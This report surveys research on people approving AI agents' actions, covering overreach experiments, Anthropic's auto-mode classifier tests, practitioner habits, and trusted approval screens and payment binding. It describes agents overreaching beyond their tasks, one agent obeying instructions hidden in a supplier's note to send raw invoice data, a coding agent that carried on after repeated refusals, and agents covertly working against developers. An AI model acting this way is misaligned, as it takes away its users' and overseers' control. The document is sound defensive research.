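The effects may be smaller in everyday life than in the laboratory. Participants were paid to concentrate and often talked to the AI for seven minutes or more, while a user may look at an approval card for a few seconds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that context explained much of the variation between studies, some of which found AI more persuasive than people and others less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers need to test manipulation in more realistic conditions, but that this raises ethical problems.

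The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, they detected no effect on a new donation decision. Fading matters a great deal in an election campaign, but it offers little protection at a confirmation step, because the householder needs to believe the story only until she taps "approve".

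AI advice can also make people more accurate. Quiz takers answered 12 more questions in every 100 correctly than people working alone when Claude argued for the right answers, and 15 fewer when it argued for wrong ones. The gain was slightly smaller, but there was less room to improve, because people working alone made only about 30 mistakes in every 100 answers. Truthful advice removed about 41 per cent of those mistakes, while deceptive advice spoiled about 22 per cent of the 70 answers they would have got right.

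Truthful arguments may have had an advantage because quiz takers could compare what Claude told them with what they already knew. The householder has never memorised her builder's account number, so unless the agent shows her the old one or she looks it up, she has much less to help her tell good advice from bad.

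## People approving the actions of AI agents

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments had something to gain from people's choices. Most requests from agents are plainer, with a line about the next action and two buttons. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people answer such requests when every description is accurate.

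Yan recruited people in the United States who did not work in software, and analysed answers from 113 of them. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to finishing the plans for a trip. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

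The participants worked in three groups:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people decided only on the actions that an AI model had not approved by itself.
- 35 people first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could choose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never".

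The table gives the share of overreach requests that people approved. For the third group, it covers only the requests that their rules sent to them.

| Overreach action | Asked about every action | Asked after a model's screening | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
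| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The airport call looks harmless, and nearly everyone allowed it. Without it, the three totals fall to about 32, 40 and 61 per cent.

### What the approvers stopped

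Human approval helped in this study. An agent with no confirmation step would have carried out all seven overreach actions. People who had to answer every request blocked about 60 per cent of them and allowed 94 per cent of the required actions, spending about eight seconds on each decision. They could evidently often tell the two kinds apart.

The remaining approvals may not all have been false approvals, since some participants may have been glad to get the lounge pass. But Yan had asked everyone beforehand how an assistant should handle similar situations. In the group that wrote rules, 56 of the overreach requests that reached a user matched a situation for which that user had answered "Never", and users approved 24 of those requests.

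A difference in wording may explain some of these reversals. The earlier question was about an assistant that decides to read "your private messages, which you didn't ask it to touch", while the approval request described the action as "Read your private messages". Both are accurate, but users are reminded only in the first that the action was the assistant's idea. Yan did not test this explanation, and some people may instead have changed their minds once they saw a specific case.

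### Why "Ask me first" settled so little

Writing rules in advance let more overreach through than answering every request, even though it allows people to decide before the agent is waiting for an answer. Agents carried out 60 per cent of the overreach in the group with rules, compared with 40 per cent in the group that answered every request.

Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for ten. The effect on the group's 245 overreach actions was as follows:

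1. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "Do it automatically" rules let 15 through.
2. "Ask me first" rules sent the other 199 to the user.
3. The user approved 133 of those and refused 66.

An "Ask me first" rule leaves the decision itself until the agent asks. The person then has to decide in the middle of a task, looking at one line of text, which is the situation the rule was supposed to improve on.

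Choosing it was still reasonable in many cases. A single rule about spending covered both the airport ride, which the user wanted, and the lounge pass, which the user hadn't asked for, so "Never" would have blocked both. For private information, every action in the simulated day was overreach, so "Never" would have blocked nothing the user wanted. Only ten of the 35 people chose "Never" there, but they couldn't have known beforehand what would happen that day.

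It is less clear why people with rules approved so many of the requests they saw. Those who objected most to an action may have blocked it with a "Never" rule, leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, since this group let more overreach through even when the automatic blocks are counted. Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed that any request they saw had already passed some check.

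Yan suggests narrower rules, which an agent could propose after seeing a pattern in the user's answers. The householder might let her agent pay accounts she has paid before and have it ask about new ones. She would then get fewer requests, and the one about account 7741 would stand out more. Such rules need software that recognises which actions they cover. When Yan tested a classifier that sorted agents' tools into categories, a "Never" rule would have missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked.

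### When a model screens the requests first

The second group's results are in some ways the most discouraging. The screening model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven examples of overreach. So 70 per cent of the requests this group saw were overreach, compared with 39 per cent in the group that saw every action. People in the second group also knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure.

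Under the approver's decision rule, a much higher chance of harm should lead to more refusals. But this group approved 46.1 per cent of the overreach, slightly more than the 40.3 per cent in the group that saw every request. The gap is well within the margin of error, but there is no sign that screening made people more suspicious. The approval card could have helped by stating why the model had declined to approve the action.

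All these results come from a small study with a single author. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then put all later recruits in the rules group to even up the numbers. This probably does not explain the main result, that rules blocked less overreach than answering every request did. The difference was 20 percentage points in the full sample and 25 without the later recruits, although excluding them leaves only 16 people in the rules group. The difference between rules and model screening is less certain, and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

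The exercise also put nobody's money or messages at risk, and it took only about 11 minutes. People might look harder at a request to access their own bank account. But overreach was far more common than it would be in ordinary use, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when there are fewer to find.

### A planted command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test, involving software work. It compares human approval of commands from the company's coding agent with "auto mode", in which a classifier decides instead. The classifier is an AI model that labels each action as safe to run or not.

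Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved the request.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier stopped 937 of them (89 per cent). Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a decline consistent with experiments on repeated warnings. If the testers who reached 50 requests were also the fastest clickers, though, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than a change during the session.

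Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the testers seem to have done worse than usual on the commands the classifier also missed.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, because it sells the product to people who want agents to work for longer without interruption, and it published the comparison in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its individual and small-team customers. The design favoured the classifier in one respect, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. The announcement also gives no rate of false refusals for the testers or the classifier in this test, even though a classifier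 that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, measures both errors. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from employees' real work and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The second sample is small, but its cases resemble Yan's overreach more than a planted command does.

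In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it could mistake a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) for permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

The article concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The later announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The evidence suggests that the classifier is much better than a distracted person at spotting obvious danger, but nobody has yet shown that it is better than an attentive owner of the system.

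Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The results also depend on an AI model's grading of the harm.

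### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. That may be true, but it can't be inferred from the approval rate alone.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. A reviewer who stops all 100 dangerous requests but also rejects 2,900 safe ones, perhaps because they would waste time, approves 97 per cent. So does a reviewer who stops only 14 dangerous requests and rejects 2,986 safe ones. When dangerous requests are this rare, how well reviewers detect them barely affects the approval rate.

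A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's earlier article put the rate at 93 per cent. Since then, users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at proposing things they want. Planting a dangerous request, as in the 1,053-person test, gives a much better measure because the researcher knows that users should reject it.

The settings people choose are stronger evidence that they find permission requests tiresome. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In practice, then, without a classifier there would often be no check on what the agent does.

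### How practitioners decide

Software practitioners describe much the same habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents at work and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions:

- 48 per cent said they read requests carefully;
- 34 per cent said they skim them;
- 21 per cent said they approve by default;
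- 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time.

People gave reasons for not reading every request closely. One interviewee called doing so "exhausting", and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. In the survey, 77 per cent said they take more care when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent when a request is unexpected.

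These shortcuts are sensible because, like the decision rule, they direct effort to requests where the possible loss or the chance of harm is higher. But a requester could exploit them. The builder's invoice is expected and paying it fits the task, so little besides the transfer of money would prompt extra scrutiny.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers. They were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how careful they are. The study is also limited because twelve of them worked at the same company and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which made live monitoring optional and later review easy. Longer tasks would leave more to check.

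Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing the same goal either. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, a coding agent stopped asking and carried on with its work. The agent may have found a harmless alternative, but the practitioner could not tell. Trying another method is useful if the user objected only to the first one, but worrying if the user objected to the goal itself. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean.

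### Problems that don't announce themselves

People watch more closely after something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the checks and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects and remained highly confident, sometimes because they had run only general checks that could not have exposed the problem.

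In earlier interviews by the same team, one person said that an AI system citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Another said they barely looked at an agent's work unless it failed. Someone approving a fraudulent payment sees no such sign of a problem, because the transfer goes through normally and the builder doesn't complain until a week later.

Compromised agents make it harder for people to judge which actions to approve. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, 94 per cent of developers failed to detect that an agent was working against them during a task of about five hours. *Are You Sure?* (2026) also reports that susceptibility was widespread among 303 people exposed to deception through an agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort.

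### Putting the history beside the request

Making requests easier to check seems to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

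Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

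The last screen showed the user's instruction and explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It did not indicate whether sending the attachment would break the instruction. Software outside the agent's control supplied the facts, so the results depend on the screen being accurate.

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. Arranging it may have helped further, but only 20 people used each screen, and the estimate was compatible with no effect. Arrangement made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each of the last two screens.

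Compared with the short description, the better screen prevented about 31 unsafe approvals per 100 unsafe requests, but it added about six refusals per 100 legitimate requests and 17 seconds per decision. On the householder's earlier figures, it would be worth using if more than about one request in 500 were harmful, which is a higher rate than the one in 1,000 assumed for builders' invoices. However, as in the payment experiment, wary volunteers probably refused more legitimate requests than they would at home, so the true break-even rate is likely to be lower.

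### Asking during the task or at the end

The studies so far concern what an agent asks and shows. An agent must also decide when to ask, and many present only the finished work. Zhou and colleagues, whose scheduling model appeared earlier, found that seven of eight people in their preliminary interviews disliked this. Nobody wanted to approve every step either, and one person said that in that case, "I'd rather do it myself."

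In the main experiment, people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant had seven trials, six of which contained an error. The participant had to find and correct the error, and the agent then redid the later steps.

Checks during the task saved about 14 per cent of the time overall, but the effect depended heavily on when the agent went wrong. They saved about 29 per cent when the error came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Each check was 38 per cent quicker than a check at the end because there were fewer steps to look through.

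Most participants thought that checks along the way helped to prevent harmful errors, but the experiment measured time, not harm. It also assumed that the agent could redo its work. A shopping cart is easy to fix, but a payment to a fraudster or an email to the wrong person may be impossible to undo. A check at the end comes too late for those actions, even if it saves time. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is expected to be.

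People were unreliable judges of when to check an agent's work. They considered shopping trivial and expected few interruptions, though the agents often failed at it. A schedule based on actual error rates would therefore interrupt them more often than they thought necessary.

Another approach is to predict the user's answer and ask only when the prediction is uncertain. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, collected 205 people's decisions about sharing data with an imaginary assistant. Their model predicted those decisions with 85 per cent accuracy overall, and its high-confidence predictions were 94 per cent accurate.

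A model trained on what people approve could remove many pointless requests, but it will also learn their mistakes. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. An assistant trained on the approvals of Yan's participants would wrongly predict that many of them are willing to have their private messages read.

### Reviewing a plan and reviewing each action

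Some agents present a plan before they start. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, which come before the work begins, describe a whole approach and appear far less often than requests to run a command.

However, a rejection does not necessarily mean better protection, because a developer may turn down a safe plan for using the wrong library. To learn whether people catch more danger in plans, someone would have to plant dangerous ones, and Anthropic's announcement reports no such test.

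*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two kinds of review. In a simulation, 248 people used an assistant for six everyday tasks. Some could edit its plan, some could check and correct each action, and others could do both or neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly in three cases with different problems.

| Task | Where the assistant went wrong | Neither | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
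|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | The plan put both exchanges in one step, so it missed one | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | The plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Change an alarm | The plan was sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |

Each kind of review helped only with errors at its own stage. Checking actions could not restore an exchange that was missing from the plan, and editing the plan could not prevent a bad choice of itinerary later. Even when people reviewed the right stage, most failed to fix the problem. Editing also damaged plans that had been fine, as the alarm task shows. Across all six tasks, people who did both kinds of review got 56 per cent right and people who did neither got 54 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who did both also found the work more demanding.

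Many participants trusted a plan because it looked plausible. More than 80 per cent of those who saw the currency plan but couldn't edit it said they trusted it to produce the correct outcome, though it never did. The assistant used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so today's agents would make fewer of these mistakes. Their plans would probably also look more convincing, which might make the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

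For the builder's invoice, the timing of the two reviews matters most. Suppose the householder approves a plan to "find this month's bills and pay them". The plan is good, but she approves it before the agent has opened the fraudster's email, so it doesn't mention account 7741. She could see that number when she reviews the payment itself, but by then she may be on her ninth request of the evening and reading less carefully.

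A more specific plan would help. If she had approved "pay the builder £4,000 at account 2208", the later switch to 7741 would fall outside what she had agreed to. The agent would need to ask again, and the reason for the new request would be obvious. This works only if something other than the agent restricts the payment to the approved account.

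## Displays and signatures that the agent cannot alter

When an agent writes its own approval request, the householder approves only the agent's description of the action. Security researchers have shown that the approval screens of real AI agents can misstate the action that will run. The technical remedy combines a trusted display with binding. A trusted display is a confirmation screen that software produces from the real action and that the agent cannot alter. Binding is a technical guarantee that only the exact action the householder approved can go ahead.

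For a payment, they could work as follows:

1. The agent requests a payment. Software outside the agent, probably the bank's, turns the request into a complete record of the account to debit, the account to credit, the amount and the date.
2. The software computes a hash of that record. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and changing one digit of the account number produces a different hash.
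3. The software shows the record to the householder on a screen that the agent can neither draw on nor answer.
4. She approves with her fingerprint or PIN. Her phone then signs the hash, along with a one-time number and an expiry time, using a secret key that the agent doesn't have.
5. Just before paying, the bank checks the signature and computes the hash of the payment it is about to make. If the two hashes differ, or the approval has expired, it refuses.
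6. The bank marks the approval as used, so that it can't authorise a second payment.

Without the trusted display, the householder would be signing a string of characters based on the agent's summary. If the bank didn't compare the hashes, a compromised agent could show her a payment to account 2208 and send one to 7741. If the approval had no expiry or one-use limit, the agent could use it to pay the same bill twice. None of these safeguards helps if the agent also knows her banking password, because it can then log in and pay without asking.

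### The invoice on two screens

Suppose the agent has read the fraudster's email and prepared the transfer to account 7741. The householder might see either of these screens:

| | The agent's own summary | A trusted display |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay the builder's invoice, £4,000 | Send £4,000.00 by bank transfer |
| Destination | Not shown | Account ending 7741 |
| Payment history | Not shown | You have never paid this account. You sent this builder's deposit to the account ending 2208. |
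| Reason | The invoice is due | From the agent, not checked: the builder has moved banks. |
| What a yes covers | Not shown | This payment only, once, within ten minutes |

The amount and destination come directly from the payment, so displaying them requires no judgement. The payment history comes from the bank's records, which a fraudster with access to the builder's mailbox can't edit. To use that history, the bank must know that both payments are meant for the same builder, perhaps because the householder saved him as a payee. A UK bank could also show the result of Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the payee's name matches the account.

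Showing the account number from the invoice would be harder because invoices have no fixed layout. If the agent read the invoice, the trusted display would again show a number supplied by the agent.

The designer also has to decide whether to show the agent's explanation. Removing it would prevent the agent from reassuring the householder with a false story, but she would also lose useful facts, such as which of two invoices the payment is for. Labelling the explanation as unchecked is a compromise that works only if she reads the label.

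### From signed documents to payment codes

The principle "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) comes from digital signatures and is older than AI agents. It requires the document on the signer's screen to match the data that the signature covers. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that this is strictly impossible, because nobody sees the bits of an electronic document, only one representation of them. Two programs may display the same file differently, for example if one hides a comment or fills in today's date. This is less of a problem for payments than for contracts, because a payment consists of a few short fields that fit on one screen.

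European law applies a similar principle to payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* requires "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments, on the grounds that they carry a higher risk of fraud. Under Article 5, the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and the payment firm may accept the code only for that amount and payee.

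If malware on a customer's computer changes the destination after she has obtained her code, the code no longer matches the payment and the bank should reject it. But if the malware changes the destination before she obtains the code, the bank will issue a valid code for a payment to the criminal's account. She is then protected only if she reads the payee's details before using the code.

The linking can also be incomplete. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority, some hardware tokens accept only digits, so they can't calculate a code over a full international account number, which contains letters. A code calculated from part of the number leaves the rest unprotected.

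### Do people notice an altered account number?

AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, studied a common way of confirming payments. The customer enters a payment on a computer, and the bank texts her the details it received and a code. She checks the details and, if they match what she intended, copies the code into the computer. An infected computer can change the payment but not the text message.

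*Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Josang, 2010) reports an experiment in which volunteers acted as customers of a simulated bank and the researchers altered some of the payments. The attacks succeeded 21 per cent of the time when half the digits of the account number had changed, and 61 per cent of the time when only one digit in eight had changed.

The text messages were accurate and arrived on a separate device, yet about a fifth of people still approved a payment to an obviously different account. They had no money of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. The 61 per cent figure matters less in practice, because a criminal would need to control an account whose number is almost identical to the right one. International account numbers also contain check digits that expose any single wrong digit.

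The test was easier than the householder's situation in one way, because the volunteers knew which account they meant to pay. "Account ending 7741" may look fine to the householder even if she reads it carefully.

Alzomai and colleagues concluded that a machine should make the comparison. They proposed that the customer photograph the computer screen with her phone. The phone would read the details from the picture and compare them with the bank's text message, so an attacker would have to compromise both the computer and the phone. When 12 people made 60 attempts with an iPhone 3GS, the phone converted the picture into usable text 49 times (82 per cent). Today's phones would presumably do better.

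*IntegriScreen* (2020) also uses a phone to supervise what appears on a computer screen. In a preliminary user study, the researchers simulated 56 attacks, each altering three consecutive characters of the payment data. In one type of attack, a single participant failed to correct a value that had changed shortly before submission. The study is too small for a reliable success rate, but it supports having software make the comparison.

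However, comparing the screen with the bank's message wouldn't catch the builder fraud, because the agent intends to pay account 7741 and the bank receives that instruction. To find the discrepancy, the software has to compare the payment with a record older than the fraudster's email, such as the deposit to account 2208, so the payment history is probably the most valuable line on the trusted display.

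A separate device also protects the user only while the attacker does not control it. In 2012, attackers used the Eurograbber malware to steal more than €36 million from about 30,000 customers of European banks that sent payment details and codes by text message.

### Typing a number to approve a login

Another way to make people look is to ask for something other than a tap. Companies often protect accounts by sending a prompt to the owner's phone whenever someone enters the password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger repeated prompts, hoping that the owner will eventually tap "approve" by mistake or to stop the prompts.

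With number matching, the login page displays a short number that the owner has to type into the phone. An owner who is having dinner while an attacker logs in elsewhere cannot see the number, so an absent-minded tap no longer lets the attacker in. If the number has two digits and the owner types one at random, the chance of a match is 1 per cent. Over ten such guesses, the attacker's chance of getting in at least once is about 10 per cent, compared with 97 per cent in the earlier example of ten repeated requests.

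Published measurements of how many hostile logins number matching prevents are hard to find. A company that introduced it could compare how often staff approved logins they hadn't started before and after the change. The company would have to account for other security changes made at the same time and for attackers who switched to other methods.

An attacker can defeat number matching by phoning the owner, posing as the IT department, and reading out the number. Ruth followed a caller's instructions through every screen of her banking app, and typing two more digits would not have seemed strange to her. Number matching shows that the person with the phone is in contact with whoever is logging in, which usually means they are the same person.

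It also links the approval only to a login, not to anything that happens afterwards. A payment version could require the householder to type the last four digits of the builder's account, and the bank would pay only if they matched the transfer. If she copied 2208 from the invoice, the payment to the fraudster's account, which ends in 7741, would fail. If she copied the digits from the latest email, or asked her agent for them, she would type 7741 and the bank would pay the fraudster.

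### What a shopper signs in the Agent Payments Protocol

The best-known attempt to bring binding to purchases by AI agents is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification that Google announced in September 2025. It is built around two signed documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay for it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase with the shopper present:

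1. The merchant signs a checkout, which lists the goods and the price, and sends it to the shopping agent.
2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains a hash that ties it to that checkout.
3. The agent passes the mandates to a "Trusted Surface", which displays them to the shopper and obtains a signature. The Trusted Surface must run on ordinary deterministic code, with no language model involved.
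4. The company that holds the shopper's payment details verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it signed, and completes the sale.

The agent can still choose a bad product, but it can't change the price or the contents of the basket without invalidating the merchant's signature. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for online shopping, requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the full checkout, including the merchant's authorisation, so the signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's earlier signature.

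A signed checkout could help with an invoice too. If the builder had signed his first invoice with a key that the householder's software recognised, the fraudster would need that key as well as access to the mailbox to impersonate him. The fraudster could still sign a new request as a different merchant, so the software would have to detect the change of signer.

AP2 also allows purchases while the shopper is away. For these purchases, the shopper signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment firms check that the purchase falls within the limits. AP2 recommends that this permission last no longer than the agent needs to finish the task.

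As with an approved plan, the protection then depends on how narrow the limits are. Narrow limits are easy to write for a bill, because the shopper can name the account, but much harder for a holiday, because the shopper doesn't yet know which hotel the agent will find.

Some of AP2's rules rely on the agent's good behaviour. To prevent repeat purchases, the shopping agent is supposed to wait until it has received a rejection of one open mandate before presenting another. A compromised agent might ignore this rule, so the merchant or payment firm has to be able to detect reuse. AP2 also lets one company play several or all of the roles, so the agent's developer could run the Trusted Surface. The Trusted Surface should still protect the shopper against instructions planted on a web page, because those instructions affect the agent and not the separate display code, but it offers little protection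 against a dishonest developer.

AP2 is still under development. In April 2026 Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, and released version 0.2, which added purchases with no human present. The FIDO Alliance (2026) said its payments working group would review and develop the protocol together with Verifiable Intent, a framework contributed by Mastercard. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 covers how people define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent covers how others verify it as evidence.

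Card companies may end up with more than one method for sharing what a consumer authorised an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, is developing its own framework.

### Showing what a command will really do

A payment is easy to display because its important facts are an amount and an account. A coding agent's commands are harder. They may be long, may run other files and may mean nothing to the person approving them. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the desired property "consent integrity" and sets four conditions for it:

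- Trusted software computes the description from the real action and ignores the agent's account of it.
- The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go or whether the command destroys anything permanently.
- The agent can't draw on the approval screen, cover it or answer for the user.
- No other action can run under the same approval.

No program can work out what every command will do, so Weng requires only that the software label any command it can't analyze "uninspectable," ask the user about it, and never present it as safe.

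Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of code, analyses commands, writes the descriptions and binds each approval to a hash. Weng has not implemented the rest of the design. Weng assumes that the agent can reach the computer only through this software and can't tamper with the approval screen. Both assumptions are hard to meet on a developer's own laptop, where the agent and the approval prompt often share a terminal window.

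Weng's main test used two public collections compiled by other people. One, GTFOBins, lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs and yielded 1,330 commands. The other, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The table shows how the prototype handled them, with percentages rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Result | Misuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the user and named a specific danger | 30% | 9% |
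| Asked the user and marked the command uninspectable | 60% | 87% |
| Let the command run without asking | 10% | 4% |

The prototype prompted the user for 90 per cent of the misuses and nearly 96 per cent of the normal commands. The "uninspectable" label was more common among normal commands than misuses, so it gives the user no reason to be suspicious. A named danger is more informative, since it appeared about three times as often for misuses as for normal commands. The comparison is rough because the two collections cover different programs, and real developers use a few common commands far more than the rest.

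A person who saw this many prompts would probably stop reading them, as many of Anthropic's testers seem to have done. A truthful display is of little use to someone who approves requests without reading it.

Weng traces the problem to the list of programs that the prototype trusts. Most of the "uninspectable" labels appeared because a program wasn't on the list, and all of the misuses that ran without a prompt used programs on the list. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but more missed misuses. Some of the 133 misses were minor, as 85 wrote files to temporary folders and eight did harmless things such as creating a directory.

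Weng also tested the software on 22 purpose-written malicious cases, and it flagged all of them. Because the same author wrote the software and the cases, Weng regards the public collections as the better test. An earlier version had also scored perfectly on its author's own cases while missing common misuses. The binding worked in all three attempts to swap one action for another after approval. This confirms that the code does what it should, but does not show whether agents could find a way around it.

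No people took part in the study. Weng promises only that the display will be faithful, and leaves open whether anyone would understand it.

### AI approvers with a truthful screen

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested a trusted display with 15 current language models as the approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of the harmful requests when the agent wrote the descriptions, and 98 per cent when they had a trusted display.

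The models also refused 16 per cent of near misses, which are legitimate requests designed to resemble harmful ones. Most of these refusals were caused by a placeholder that the researchers had left in their test material, so a finished product might do better. Legitimate requests should be refused even less often in everyday use, because most of them are not near misses.

The result shows that the display can contain enough information to expose a harmful request. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would use that information. A language model processes every line of a request, no matter how many requests it has already reviewed. In the earlier experiment with 80 volunteers, adding the exact details of the action cut unsafe approvals by only 12 percentage points. The two studies used different requests, but the difference in results suggests that an accurate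 display helps AI approvers far more than it helps people.

A program that approves everything for the householder can also be mistaken or manipulated, and it may lack information about what the householder wants. A program could still help by reading the text first and pointing the householder to the line about account 2208.

Kodathala and colleagues found that a trusted display on the computer running the agent was enough in their tests, and that showing the request on a second device brought no measurable gain. A second device should matter more when malware controls the whole computer, including the software that draws the trusted display. For an ordinary user, making sure the screen shows the request accurately seems more urgent than buying a second device.

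### Several signers and one false screen

Large organisations often require several people to sign a transfer. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet had this protection. They had tampered with the signers' web interface so that it displayed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the data the signers approved gave the thieves control of the wallet.

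The signatures were genuine, and the system executed exactly what they covered. Binding worked, but it helped the thieves because the display was false. The signers also had separate hardware devices, but these did not show the transaction in a form that people could easily interpret. All the signers looked at the same false display, so their errors were almost perfectly correlated, as in the earlier example of two approvers who read one account.

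The signers would have been safer if at least one of them had decoded the transaction with different software. Similarly, a company that pays suppliers through an AI agent could have the second approver open the payment in the bank's own system instead of the agent's dashboard.

### A true account number and a false reason

The trusted display shows the householder the payment accurately, but she still has to decide whether the builder really moved banks, because the software can show that the account is new but not why. If she believes the fraudster's email, she may read every line, agree that £4,000 is going to account 7741, and sign.

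Accurate descriptions don't prevent bad approvals, even when nobody is lying. Yan's participants approved overreach that the screen described correctly. A persuasive requester makes the problem worse, because a caller like Ruth's could also coach the victim to approve a request despite what a trusted display shows.

A trusted display may add almost no protection for an investor in a fake fund, because the payment details it shows are all correct. Even if it shows that she has never paid this account before, the same would be true the first time she paid into any genuine investment.

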